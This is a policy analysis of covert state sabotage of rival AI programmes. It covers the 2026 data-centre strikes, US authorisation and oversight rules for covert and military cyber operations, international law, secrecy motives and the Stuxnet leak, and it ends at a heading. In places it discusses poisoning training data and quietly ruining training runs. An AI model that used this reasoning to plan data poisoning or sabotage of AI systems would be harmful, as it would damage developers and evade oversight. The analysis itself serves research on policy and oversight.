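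This argument is convincing about the direction of the effect, but the 90 per cent figure seems too high. The chips belong to many companies, which would object, and they are in different places with different networks and software. A government could not quickly combine them into one efficient training run. Taking them from customers would also cut the revenue that pays for new chips. The government could have concentrated its compute without being attacked, so the attack only makes a difference if the government would otherwise have lacked the will or the political support to do so.

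The delay would also be less useful to the attacker if the victim nationalised its project. Its government would probably move the project to protected sites under military supervision, and be less willing to discuss limits on AI with the country that attacked it. The attacker might want the time for safety research, but the victim might spend it building cyberweapons. Covert sabotage has an advantage as long as it stays undiscovered, because a government that blames bad luck for a disappointing model has no reason to nationalise the project.

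### The data centres hit in 2026

Attacks damaged data centres in at least five countries in 2026, all during wars. On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was also damaged. Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site deliberately, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026), but Help Net Security attributes the damage to debris from a drone that had been shot down. All three sites went offline, which disrupted banks, payments and delivery apps across the region.

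Amazon told customers that the strikes had damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and that water from the fire-suppression systems had caused further damage. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* (2026) cites a Financial Times report of another drone strike on an Amazon site in Bahrain on 1 April. In July, Iran said it had attacked Amazon's facilities in Bahrain again, and satellite images confirmed damage at two sites, according to Thanh Niên's *Mục tiêu 'đắt giá' trong chiến trận thời AI*.

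In September Amazon said it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" held only at two of the sites it had lost in March. But most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. The attack therefore briefly delayed customers who had copies elsewhere, while those without copies lost their data permanently. An AI developer that kept copies of its model weights elsewhere would likewise lose computing time but not the model.

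Besides the April strike on the data centre at Iran's Sharif University, Thanh Niên describes a March attack on a Tehran data centre belonging to the state-owned Bank Sepah. The March attack disrupted services at the bank and at other financial companies.

Russia and Ukraine began attacking each other's data centres in the autumn. Russia reportedly attacked six Ukrainian data centres, according to Thanh Niên. An attack on 23 September destroyed a Kyiv data centre belonging to MiroHost, a web-hosting company. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, reports that it affected only about one customer in 20, because MiroHost had already reserved enough capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia.

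Ukraine's retaliation hit a much more concentrated target. Its drones struck a Yandex data centre at Sasovo on 8 October, another at Kaluga the next day and a third at Vladimir on 11 October. They then hit a site belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, on 14 October and one serving the social network VKontakte on 18 October. América TeVé's *Ataques de Ucrania a centros de datos rusos interrumpen servicios* gives these dates and reports that Sasovo housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers. Yandex had practised for losing one of its six data centres, but lost three in four days.

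The damage was clearly serious, but estimates of the delay are vague. Yandex said several modules at Kaluga were completely out of operation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* (2026). Most experts expected repairs to take months, if not years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine’s strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*, and the internet campaigner Mikhail Klimarev said the attacks set Russia "far behind in the AI race". The security researcher Oleg Shakirov was more cautious, saying that nobody really knew how large the damage was, though it was presumably considerable because two sites were still out of action, according to Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*.

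Russia will find it hard to replace what it lost. Yandex's supercomputers use Nvidia's A100, an American chip that sanctions prevent Russia from buying openly, and world demand for data-centre equipment is high. Slow growth also makes any loss last longer. If an attack destroys half of a company's compute but the company still adds new capacity on schedule, a company that was growing 2.5-fold a year returns to its old level in about five months. One that was growing by 20 per cent a year needs more than two years. Both growth rates are invented, but they illustrate how the same strike could set Russia back for much longer than the United States.

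The strikes probably made little difference to the wider AI race, because Russia was already far behind. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate that Russia was as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. The sites were also small compared with those of leading developers. Kaluga, which Yandex designed as its largest data centre, has a capacity of 63 megawatts, about a twelfth of the estimated power draw of the Anthropic and Amazon site in Indiana.

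### What open strikes can say about hidden ones

These attacks are poor evidence for how long covert sabotage would delay AI research, because delaying it was probably not their main purpose. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that attacking data centres can make strategic sense where they host military as well as civilian work. The US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud. A senior official familiar with the Ukrainian operation told Politico that Kyiv wanted to show the Russians it could respond in kind.

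Outages are also much easier to measure than lost research. Millions of Russians noticed when their payment and taxi apps stopped working, but only Yandex knows which training runs it lost, and it has said little about the damage. Even visible effects can be misleading. After the strikes, President Zelensky suggested that Russian bot activity on social media had fallen, but *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services*, in Tom's Hardware, cites a report by the internet company Cloudflare that the bot traffic had only moved to other hosts.

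Services can often move like this, but a large training run is hard to move. A bank can run its payment system from another country once it has a backup there. Training a leading model takes a very large number of chips working closely together, and Mint (2026) notes that many small sites cannot replace such a cluster. A developer that lost its main cluster would need another of similar size, and its competitors would probably be using most of them. An attack that MiroHost's customers barely noticed might therefore have stopped a training run for months.

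Explosives also cause much more physical damage than a saboteur who wants to stay hidden normally could. If a covert attack permanently disabled 5 per cent of a country's compute while that compute was growing 2.5-fold a year, the country would lose about three weeks by either formula. But a hidden fault can waste compute for months before the developer starts repairs.

A saboteur could gain more time by ruining one important training run than by disabling the same number of chips at random. If a run takes six months and the developer discovers only at the end that the model is useless, the developer loses up to six months, plus the time needed to find the cause, unless it can restart from a snapshot saved before the sabotage.

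The country may lose much less time than the sabotaged developer does. If a second company is three months behind the first and the saboteur leaves it alone, the country reaches a given milestone at most about three months late. To gain more time, the saboteur would have to get inside several competing companies and remain undetected in all of them.

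## How the United States authorises a covert attack

Suppose the US government wants to disrupt a data centre in a rival country, where a company is training an AI model that worries US officials. American hackers would switch off the cooling and make the shutdown look like a breakdown. The president could authorise this as a covert action under Title 50 of the US Code (the collected federal laws) and probably give the job to the CIA. Alternatively, the armed forces could do it as a secret military operation under Title 10. The hackers might do the same things either way, but different officials could approve the attack, and different members of Congress would hear about it at different times.

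### The scandals behind the rules

For most of the Cold War, presidents had no legal duty to tell Congress about covert action. Congress had no intelligence committees when Eisenhower authorised the overthrow of Iran's government in 1953. DeVine notes that some have called Congress's attitude before 1974 "benign neglect".

Congress became more assertive after the press revealed CIA programmes in Southeast Asia. The Hughes-Ryan amendment, which President Ford signed on 30 December 1974, barred spending on a covert action until the president had issued a finding that described it and declared it important to national security. A week before Ford signed it, the journalist Seymour Hersh had reported that the CIA was spying on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. In 1975 each house of Congress set up a committee to investigate.

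The Church Committee, a Senate panel chaired by Senator Frank Church, investigated CIA plots to kill foreign leaders such as Fidel Castro. It often could not establish whether a president had approved the plots, because officials had avoided discussing them plainly or writing them down. This protected presidents from blame but left nobody clearly responsible. A finding signed by the president removes that protection inside the government, while the United States can still deny its role to everyone else. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977.

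President Carter did not tell Congress before the military tried and failed to rescue American hostages in Iran in April 1980. Later that year Congress passed a law that generally required advance notice, but allowed the president to limit it to eight congressional leaders.

The Reagan administration then ignored the new system. In the mid-1980s it secretly sold weapons to Iran and used some of the proceeds to support the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, after Congress had cut off military aid to them. According to Reagan's national security adviser, who later tore up the document, the president signed one finding after the CIA had already helped with a shipment of missiles. In another finding, from January 1986, Reagan told the CIA's director not to inform Congress.

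Congress wrote the current rules in response to the Iran-Contra affair. President George H. W. Bush refused to sign one version in 1990 but signed another in August 1991. The affair explains much of the detail in the rules. For example, a finding has to name every agency with a significant role because White House staff had run much of the affair. It also has to disclose outside participants because foreign governments and private donors had helped to pay for the affair.

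### The intelligence route

The U.S. statute *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (50 U.S.C. 3093) sets the rules for covert action. It defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, where the government intends that its role will not be apparent or publicly acknowledged. Secretly disabling the data centre would fit this definition, but copying the company's model would not, because the statute exempts activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence.

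The exemption for intelligence means that the hardest part of a sabotage operation may be over before anyone asks the president for a finding. An American agency could spend a year or more inside the data centre's network, mainly to learn about the rival's AI, without needing a finding. It would still have to tell the intelligence committees about significant activities, generally within 14 days of deciding that they are reportable. In especially sensitive cases it may brief only the committees' four leaders, a practice that DeVine says has no basis in statute.

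The president must declare in the finding that the attack is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must name each agency that will fund the attack or take a significant part in it, perhaps the CIA and the NSA. It must also specify whether the government expects to use anyone outside its control in a significant way, such as an allied intelligence service. The statute does not require an estimate of how long the data centre would be out of action or how many civilian services would fail as a result, though the president's advisers may well ask for one.

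The president can approve an attack without a written finding if there is no time to prepare one. Someone must record the decision when the president makes it and turn that record into a written finding within 48 hours. The 48 hours are only for writing the finding, and do not give the president extra time to tell Congress. A carefully planned attack on a data centre would seldom need this exception, because officials could draft the finding during the months of preparation. A finding also cannot approve anything that has already happened, so an agency that switched off a data centre's cooling before the president approved it could not get permission afterwards.

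Normally the president must report the finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees as soon as possible, and before the operation begins. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may report it only to the Gang of Eight: the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. An attack on a rival power's leading AI company would presumably be sensitive enough for a president to want to restrict the report in this way.

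The restriction has conditions, most of which Congress added in 2010. The president must give the eight leaders written reasons for it, tell the other committee members that a restricted finding exists, and give them a general description of the finding. At least every 180 days, the president must either open the finding to both committees or explain in writing why it has to stay restricted. The training run assumed earlier lasts about six months, so it might be over before most committee members can read the finding that authorised the attack on it.

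The law also covers cases where the president gives no advance notice. The president must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. Congress did not define "timely". When Bush accepted the 1991 reform, he said he expected to give notice within a few days, but claimed a constitutional right to wait longer.

Even full notice in advance does not give Congress a vote on the attack. If the intelligence committees receive the finding at noon, the attack can lawfully begin at one o'clock, whatever their members think of it. The committees can object, demand documents and ask for the legal basis, and Congress can deny money for later operations.

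The duty to inform continues once an operation is under way. The president must report significant changes, and judges their significance partly by whether they risk lives, cost a great deal or could seriously damage diplomatic relations if they became public. If the hackers could no longer reach the cooling controls and the CIA proposed destroying the site's main transformer instead, the change would almost certainly require a new notice. The agencies must also report significant failures. Without this rule, a failed attempt to slow a rival could stay hidden from almost everyone.

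A finding may not authorise a breach of the Constitution or of any US statute, though the clause that sets this limit does not mention international law. The limit does not rule out hacking abroad, because the main American computer-crime law exempts lawfully authorised intelligence activities. It could matter more if the rival company rented computers from an American cloud provider, because the provider's owners and customers have rights under US law.

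The statute also bans any covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". The CIA could not, for instance, secretly place articles in American newspapers blaming the shutdown on the rival's incompetence, and a president could not order the attack to win votes for a defence bill. But the ban depends on intention, which is hard to prove. If the CIA planted the same story in a foreign newspaper and American journalists repeated it, the agency could say it had meant to deceive only foreigners.

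### The military route

Traditional military activities are exempt from the definition of covert action, so they need neither a finding nor notice to the intelligence committees under section 3093. Congress did not define the phrase in the 1991 law, but negotiators from the two houses explained in a report that they meant operations under a US military commander, connected with fighting that was under way or expected, where the United States would acknowledge its role in the operation as a whole. A secret attack on a data centre in peacetime would probably not have met that description.

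In 2018 Congress made it much easier to authorise a secret military cyberattack. The annual defence act for 2019 amended section 394 of Title 10 so that a clandestine military operation in cyberspace counts as a traditional military activity, even if the government intends to keep it unacknowledged. Such an operation does not trigger the covert-action rules, which normally apply outside cyberspace when the government hides the American role.

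The operation still needs a military purpose. It can be part of an operation plan that the president or defence secretary has approved in anticipation of hostilities or otherwise directed. It can also aim to deter or defend against attacks on American networks, or support what the law calls "information related capabilities". Congress affirmed that such operations may take place where there is no fighting, including to prepare for a conflict or deter one. Pentagon lawyers could fairly easily justify an attack on the data centre on these grounds. They might argue that the new model would soon be finding weaknesses in American military networks, or that delaying it would help to deter a war over Taiwan. The argument would be harder to make if the real purpose was to protect the market share of American AI companies.

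The 2018 change applies only to cyberspace. If special forces physically damaged the data centre's power supply, the older description of traditional military activities would presumably still apply. The Senate Intelligence Committee wrote in 1990 that it would expect a finding if the military secretly recruited foreigners to take part in a possible operation. So if Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, needed to recruit an engineer to carry malware into the building, as someone did at Natanz, its lawyers would have more trouble avoiding the intelligence route.

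Under section 394, either the president or the defence secretary can authorise the attack. How much the secretary may decide alone depends largely on the classified National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which President Trump issued in 2018. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, said in 2020 that it allowed the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the secretary for time-sensitive cyber operations. Before the memorandum, other departments, including State, took part in a longer approval process. According to Lawfare's *President Biden’s Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations*, an official with delegated authority could make decisions that would otherwise have gone to the National Security Council.

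The Biden administration began to review the memorandum in 2022. CyberScoop's *State to gain authorities to monitor DOD cyber ops* reports that, in one dispute, the State Department wanted more say over whether to warn third countries that host a server the Pentagon wants to attack. This could easily come up in an attack on a data centre, since hackers often work through computers in other countries.

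The State Department won some concessions. According to an official cited in CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon*, the Pentagon would have to send the White House details of its plans well in advance, and other agencies could formally object to an operation. It is not publicly clear how much of this survives under the second Trump administration. In practice, a defence secretary would be unlikely to order a secret attack on a nuclear-armed rival's most important AI project without asking the president. The authorisation route probably affects what Congress learns more than whether the president is involved.

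The defence secretary must notify the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both houses of Congress in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive" military cyber operation. The term covers attacks of at least medium impact on a country with which the United States is not openly at war. An attack that shut down a major data centre would surely qualify. Smaller operations should still appear in quarterly briefings on all the military's offensive cyber activity.

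| | Covert action (Title 50) | Clandestine military cyber operation (Title 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The president | The president or the defence secretary |
| Document | A written finding, if necessary up to 48 hours after the decision | A military authorisation, but no finding |
| Notice to Congress | Normally before the operation starts | Within 48 hours after a sensitive operation, plus quarterly briefings |
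| Recipients | House and Senate intelligence committees | The four defence committees |
| Restricted notice | Gang of Eight, with written reasons | No Gang of Eight option in the cyber notice rules |
| Consent of Congress | Not needed | Not needed |

### The argument over the choice of route

Critics worry that the executive branch can choose the route with the weaker oversight. In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee complained that the Pentagon was describing secret intelligence gathering as "operational preparation of the environment", meaning preparation for a possible military operation, when any such operation was distant and theoretical. As a result, the intelligence committees often did not hear about it, and the committee argued that the defence committees could not be expected to supervise activities outside their jurisdiction. The complaint was about spying and predates the 2018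 law, so it is evidence that the executive has an incentive to avoid stronger oversight, but not that it has hidden any sabotage.

If the attack on the data centre took the military route, the main loss would be advance notice to Congress. A Gang of Eight member told beforehand might persuade the president that the attack is reckless, whereas a defence committee member told two days later can only criticise it, and the rival may already be retaliating by then. However, the four defence committees have well over a hundred members in total, so the military route could in principle inform more of Congress than a restricted finding would.

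Officials had argued for years over whether secret military cyber operations were covert action. The negotiators who wrote the 2018 law said that this dispute had largely limited the Pentagon, outside war zones, to proposing operations that it could carry out openly and without deniability. They saw no reason to let the armed forces operate secretly on land, at sea and in the air but not on computer networks. Congress made this choice openly, so it would be unfair to call it a Pentagon loophole.

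Defenders of NSPM-13 emphasise speed. Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman and co-chair of a national commission on cyber policy, said in May 2022 that the memorandum had balanced delegation and accountability well. SC Magazine's *Reduced DOD cyber oversight criticized* quotes his warning that bringing in more agencies "in the midst of the execution phase" could undermine national security. He also argued that fast offensive operations help deter Russia, according to WisPolitics.

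The need for speed is a good argument for acting without a finding when the military has to disable a server that is attacking American hospitals, but it is much less convincing for the sabotage of an AI programme. If hackers need a year or more to get into position, the president has time to sign a finding and tell eight members of Congress. Even if the best moment to strike arrives suddenly, the finding could already be in place.

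More consultation could also stop military operations from accidentally interfering with espionage or diplomacy. The National Interest's *More Oversight Won’t Slow Down America’s Fight Against Ransomware* reports that this was one aim of Biden's revision. The CIA might, for example, be reading the rival developer's emails through the same network that Cyber Command wants to attack. Shutting down the data centre might then cut off the CIA's source.

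The intelligence and defence committees overlap more than critics sometimes suggest. House and Senate rules reserve places on the intelligence committees for members of the defence committees, so a few legislators may hear about operations reported to either. But they cannot freely share what they know with colleagues, and their dual membership does not mean that Congress is notified any earlier.

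### Whether sabotage would break international law

Government lawyers would also have to consider whether the attack violates international law. The Lieber Institute essay on sabotaging China's AI data, by the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, is the most direct public analysis of this question. Corn used to be Cyber Command's top lawyer, so his reasoning is probably closer to the Pentagon's than most academics' is.

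The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, except in self-defence, with the Security Council's authorisation or with the other state's consent. Corn and Jensen conclude that poisoning a rival's training data would probably not amount to force, and nor would most other cyber operations, including many that disrupt a service. But many lawyers argue that Stuxnet was a use of force because it broke centrifuges, though Corn and Jensen note that no state has said so. Switching off the data centre's cooling until the servers safely shut down would therefore be easier to defend than letting thousands of chips burn out.

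If the attack did amount to force, self-defence would be a weak justification. It requires an armed attack that has happened or is imminent, and Corn and Jensen consider it extremely unlikely that developing AI would count as one. Countermeasures would be a weak justification too. These are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take in response to another state's breach of the law, and in most cases a country that only does AI research has not committed such a breach.

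An attack short of force is still unlawful intervention if it is coercive and interferes with matters that a state is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen say that whether an attack is coercive depends on the result the attacker wants. If the United States corrupted Chinese data in order to dictate China's policy or deprive it of a protected right, the operation might be coercive. Carefully designed sabotage might not be. They would judge each case separately because there is so little state practice to draw on. They do not recommend such attacks, but they conclude that international law does not rule all of them out.

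On this reasoning, quiet sabotage may be easier to justify than MAIM, because a state that secretly makes a rival's model slightly worse is not ordering the rival's government to do anything. MAIM relies on an open threat, which looks much more like an attempt to dictate policy. If the threatened sabotage includes missile strikes on data centres, the threat may also violate the UN Charter.

Some governments do not share Corn and Jensen's premise that no rule makes cyber sabotage wrongful in itself. France, for example, declared in 2019 that a cyberattack on its computer systems could violate its sovereignty even if the attack did not amount to a use of force. An American lawyer could therefore approve an operation that an ally would call illegal, and the United States might struggle to get that ally's support once the operation became public.

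Legal advice affects how an attack is designed more than whether it is approved. If lawyers warn that burning out the chips would be a use of force, planners have a reason to propose a temporary shutdown or a corrupted dataset instead, though those methods will often delay the programme less. The Pentagon reviews cyber weapons for legality under international law and must notify the defence committees within 48 hours of using one that passed. The intelligence route is more flexible because section 3093 bans only breaches of the Constitution and US statutes. Caroline Krass, President Obama's 2013 nominee for CIA general counsel, told senators that covert action complies with international law to the extent possible, which allows for exceptions.

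### Changes in 2026

The Trump administration's most visible change in 2026 was to bring private companies into offensive hacking. In its national cyber strategy, it promised to "unleash the private-sector" to help disrupt adversaries' networks. On 12 August Trump signed a memorandum creating a programme through which approved American companies will be able to spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups that operate online, according to Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies To Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026). The companies will work under government supervision, and one official from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security must approve each operation in writing.

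The memorandum would not authorise an attack on a foreign AI developer's data centre, because its targets are criminal groups rather than states or ordinary companies, but it does show how a legal threshold can affect approval. According to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Cyber Ops Against TCOs* (2026), the two officials may not approve an operation that would probably cause death or serious injury, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. They therefore need a legal opinion on the expected damage before approving one. Companies must also put up at least $1 million, which they can lose if they break their contract.

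The programme could matter indirectly because it relies on law-enforcement powers, and the definition of covert action also excludes traditional law enforcement. If the government came to treat the secret disruption of foreign networks as ordinary police work, it could do more of it without a finding. It seems very doubtful that hacking by private contractors is "traditional" law enforcement, but the question may never reach a court because the targets are foreign criminals who are unlikely to sue.

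The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that Senator Cotton reported on 20 May, would bar intelligence agencies from supporting offensive cyber operations by private organisations. It exempts companies that work on an agency's behalf and under its supervision, and those the president has authorised. The CIA could not, for example, informally help a company that attacked a Chinese AI developer on its own initiative, unless the president approved the arrangement.

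The committee's bill does not appear to change the rules on findings. Its title on AI includes sections on the use of AI in choosing military targets and on whether AI could cause accidental escalation, but no section heading refers to covert action. The public text of such a bill would be unlikely to reveal a plan to sabotage foreign AI programmes anyway, because the amounts for individual intelligence activities are in a classified schedule that the bill forbids the president to publish, with narrow exceptions.

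Despite its warlike name, the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, has the task of coordinating the government's work on AI. This includes the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). In the announcement, quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, Trump said the force would ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", but did not mention covert operations or attacks on rivals.

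Clayton, who leads the Force, is also the director of national intelligence, and section 3093 requires the director, among other officials, to keep the intelligence committees informed of covert actions. Another member, Emil Michael, oversees research and engineering at the Pentagon. The Force could therefore discuss a rival's AI programme with people who know a great deal about it. But it has no power to approve the attack on the data centre, since the president must sign any finding, and the president or the defence secretary must approve a military attack. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* says that it has 120 days to produce a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role in managing it, so the report is due at the beginning of February 2027.

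## Why leaders keep sabotage secret and how it comes out

A US president could lawfully hide an attack on a foreign AI programme from the public and from most of Congress. But secrecy leaves fewer people to point out flaws in the plan, and the story may come out anyway. Scholars disagree about whether leaders accept these drawbacks mainly to hide the attack from their own citizens, from the rival or from the rest of the world.

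### Opposition at home

Leaders may hide an operation because they expect voters or legislators to object. Chile is a good test of this because the United States secretly worked against another democracy there. After Chileans elected Salvador Allende, a Marxist, in 1970, President Nixon ordered the CIA to keep him from taking office. The CIA failed and then supported Allende's opponents until the Chilean armed forces overthrew him in 1973.

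In *Overt Peace, Covert War?*, Downes and Lilley (2010) used mainly declassified documents on Chile to test three theories of why democracies rarely fight each other. Theories based on shared norms or on checks and balances fitted the documents poorly. Selectorate theory, which holds that leaders act mainly to keep the support of the people who can remove them and therefore avoid public failures, fitted better. A hidden failure does a leader less harm than a public one. But American leaders chose operations that were likely to fail and likely to be reported in the press, which the theory predicts they would avoid.

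American officials also had a reason to hide their role from Chileans. Open hostility would have helped Allende rally nationalists behind him, so Washington kept up a "very correct" public posture, according to the National Security Archive's *Devine and His Critic* (2014). An attack on a foreign AI programme could similarly help the victim's government nationalise AI development if it became public.

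A president who feared opposition at home would hide AI sabotage above all from critical legislators and from American companies that do business with the rival. It would matter less if the rival found out, as long as it kept quiet. But exposure can also make a president more popular. President Kennedy was astounded when his approval rating rose to 82 per cent after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018, *Grey is the new black*). A president who has told voters that China must not win the AI race might expect them to approve of sabotaging China's AI programmes.

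### Fear of escalation

The political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that governments often hide operations to keep a conflict small. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. The US government knew but kept quiet, because an angry public might have demanded a wider war. Rival powers often knew about each other's secret operations and tacitly helped hide them, according to a review of the book in Lawfare. In a passage quoted by Preble, Carson writes that secrecy appeals to democratic leaders who want to "insulate themselves from hawkish reactions".

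On this view, leaders hide their actions from hawks who would want them to do more, rather than from doves who would want them to stop. Carson accepts that leaders also hide from doves, and Small Wars Journal (2020) notes that he does not claim to explain every covert intervention.

If a state sabotages a rival's AI programme, the rival's leaders might know about the attack while the public in both countries does not. For example, Chinese officials who found malware in a training run might quietly remove it, because announcing it would create pressure to retaliate. If victims do keep quiet, that would partly explain why no case has been confirmed.

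Carson mostly studies outside powers that intervene in someone else's war, so it is unclear how far his argument applies to AI sabotage, which would hit the rival's own territory. Israel's bombing of a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria in 2007 is a closer match. Israel did not officially admit it until 2018, and Syria denied that the building was a reactor and did not retaliate. But Syria was much weaker than Israel, so it had reasons for restraint besides Israel's secrecy.

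### Broken commitments

A government may also want to break a rule without appearing to. Poznansky's *Stasis or Decay?* examines why the United States used covert force against several democracies during the Cold War. In a later book, *In the Shadow of International Law* (2020), he argues that governments tend to intervene covertly when they have no legal excuse for doing so openly. The United States tried to hide its part in the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, but it invaded Grenada openly in 1983, after neighbouring countries asked it to. The UN General Assembly still condemned the invasion of Grenada, so the excuse apparently does not have to convince everyone.

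Lindsey O'Rourke, who counted 64 covert American attempts at regime change between 1947 and 1989, found a similar motive for secrecy. It "enables the intervener to behave hypocritically", she writes in a passage quoted in War on the Rocks' *Covert Wars, To What End?*.

A government with this motive would mainly hide AI sabotage from allies and neutral countries, especially those that, like France, take a stricter legal view of cyberattacks. It might act more openly if the rival had broken a treaty limiting AI, because it could then present the attack as a response.

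There is also a purely practical reason for secrecy, which is that engineers who know about an attack can stop it.

| Reason for secrecy | Whom the leader most wants to keep in the dark | When the leader could drop the secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition at home | Voters, legislators and companies that might object | If the attack turned out to be popular |
| Fear of escalation | Hawks in both countries; the rival's leaders may know | If the leader no longer feared a wider conflict |
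| Broken commitments | Allies and neutral governments | If the leader had a plausible legal excuse |
| Surprise | The people who run the rival's computers | Once the damage was done |

Whom officials told about an operation, and what they said in private about the risk of exposure, would be better evidence of which political reason for secrecy matters most than whether the operation was kept secret. Ukraine has been open about its strikes on Russian data centres, but war weakens all the political reasons at once. Something like fast16 would have been useless if its victims had known about it, so its secrecy does not show which political reason matters most either. For American sabotage of Chinese AI, fear of escalation seems the most plausible political motive, because both countries have nuclear weapons and politicians who would demand retaliation.

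### Operations that everyone knows about

Many covert operations are not really secret. Cormac and Aldrich argue that what they share is a sponsor who does not acknowledge them. In 1964, British officials distinguished "untraceable" operations, in which nobody could prove Britain's role, from "deniable" ones, in which there might be evidence but ministers could still deny involvement in Parliament or at the United Nations. Britain's secret war against Egyptian interests in Yemen in the 1960s was at best deniable, since Egypt's President Nasser knew enough about it to send the people running it a Christmas card.

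Refusing to acknowledge an operation can still be useful after the secret is out. In February 2018, dozens of Russians died fighting US-backed forces in Syria. Cormac and Aldrich think that not having to treat this as a battle between the two countries helped both governments defuse the crisis. Leaders can also hint at an operation to look tough. In 1980 Lord Carrington, Britain's foreign secretary, refused to deny that British intelligence was sending arms to Afghanistan, partly because a denial would invite criticism at home that Britain was not backing its words with deeds. Britain was therefore hinting at more than it was doing.

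Duffield (2024), in *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, argues that covert action mainly supports the stories about security threats that matter to the people who keep a government in power. A president who had campaigned on stopping Chinese superintelligence might want voters to suspect sabotage even while refusing to confirm it.

If American hackers shut down a Chinese data centre, the operation could easily end up deniable but traceable, with Beijing certain who did it and Washington refusing to comment. If they instead made a Chinese model slightly worse, nobody would notice the attack.

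Open secrets also encourage people to blame the sponsor for things it did not do. During the insurgency in Iraq, many people believed the CIA had paid looters to steal hospital equipment. A Chinese developer that had heard of American sabotage elsewhere might blame the CIA for a training run that its own engineers had ruined.

### How the secret comes out

A government cannot count on outsiders to stay silent. Security companies earn customers and prestige by publishing what they find, even when the evidence points towards their own government. The American company Symantec helped explain both Stuxnet and fast16. In China, the security company 360 says it has identified 60 foreign hacking groups, according to Feng. But 360 is not an independent judge of American operations, because it helped the Chinese authorities investigate attacks on the 2025 Asian Winter Games, which it linked to the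 NSA.

Sabotage tools can also leak. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts widely attribute to the NSA. Within a month, somebody had used one of them, EternalBlue, to spread the WannaCry malware, which locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. A tool for corrupting AI training could be just as dangerous to its makers, because American and Chinese developers use much of the same open-source software.

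### The Stuxnet leak and General Cartwright

Insiders revealed the most about Stuxnet. The malware had been in the news since 2010, and many experts suspected the United States and Israel. On 1 June 2012 the journalist David Sanger described the secret programme behind it, code-named Olympic Games, in The New York Times and soon afterwards in a book. Based on 18 months of interviews with American, European and Israeli officials, he reported that Bush had started the programme and that Obama had accelerated it, then asked his advisers whether to stop after the code escaped from Natanz.

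Congressional Republicans demanded a criminal investigation (NPR, 2016), and some accused the White House of leaking secrets to make Obama look strong in an election year. The attorney general gave the case to the FBI and a federal prosecutor within days.

The investigation led to James Cartwright, a retired Marine general who had been vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff until August 2011. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum in Aid of Sentencing* (2017) describes how Cartwright met Sanger in January and March 2012. In February he also confirmed classified information about a country to another journalist, Daniel Klaidman, by email. The FBI interviewed Cartwright that November and showed him 37 passages from Sanger's book. He denied being the source of any and suggested other officials who might have known the information. Agents then showed him his emails with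 the two journalists, and he lost consciousness and went to hospital. Three days after the first interview, he came back and admitted providing and confirming classified information.

Nearly four years passed before prosecutors charged Cartwright. The Washington Post reported in 2015 that the case had stalled, partly because officials feared that a trial would confirm the joint operation with Israel. In October 2016 he pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI, which avoided a trial. Prosecutors never charged him with the leak itself. He said he had spoken to the journalists only to protect American interests and lives. Prosecutors dismissed this account as fabricated and asked for 24 months in prison.

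Obama pardoned Cartwright on 17 January 2017, the day the judge had been due to sentence him. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Executive Grant of Clemency* covers his lies and any other offences arising from the same facts, so it also protected him from a later charge for the leak. Just Security's *Why the Cartwright Pardon is More Important Than the Manning Commutation* argues that the pardon set a more significant precedent than Obama's decision the same day to commute the sentence of Chelsea Manning, who had given hundreds of thousands of classified documents to WikiLeaks. The pardon might somewhat reassure an official thinking of revealing an AI sabotage programme, but Cartwright still spent four years under investigation and lost his reputation.

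In trying to punish the leak, the prosecution came close to confirming Sanger's story. The sentencing memorandum says that he published "highly sensitive classified information", so at least part of his account must have been true. But the U.S. Department of Justice's press release, *Former Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Pleads Guilty*, does not mention Stuxnet or Iran, though newspapers covering the case did. In the terms British officials used in 1964, Stuxnet had become deniable rather than untraceable.

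### China's accusation about its time service

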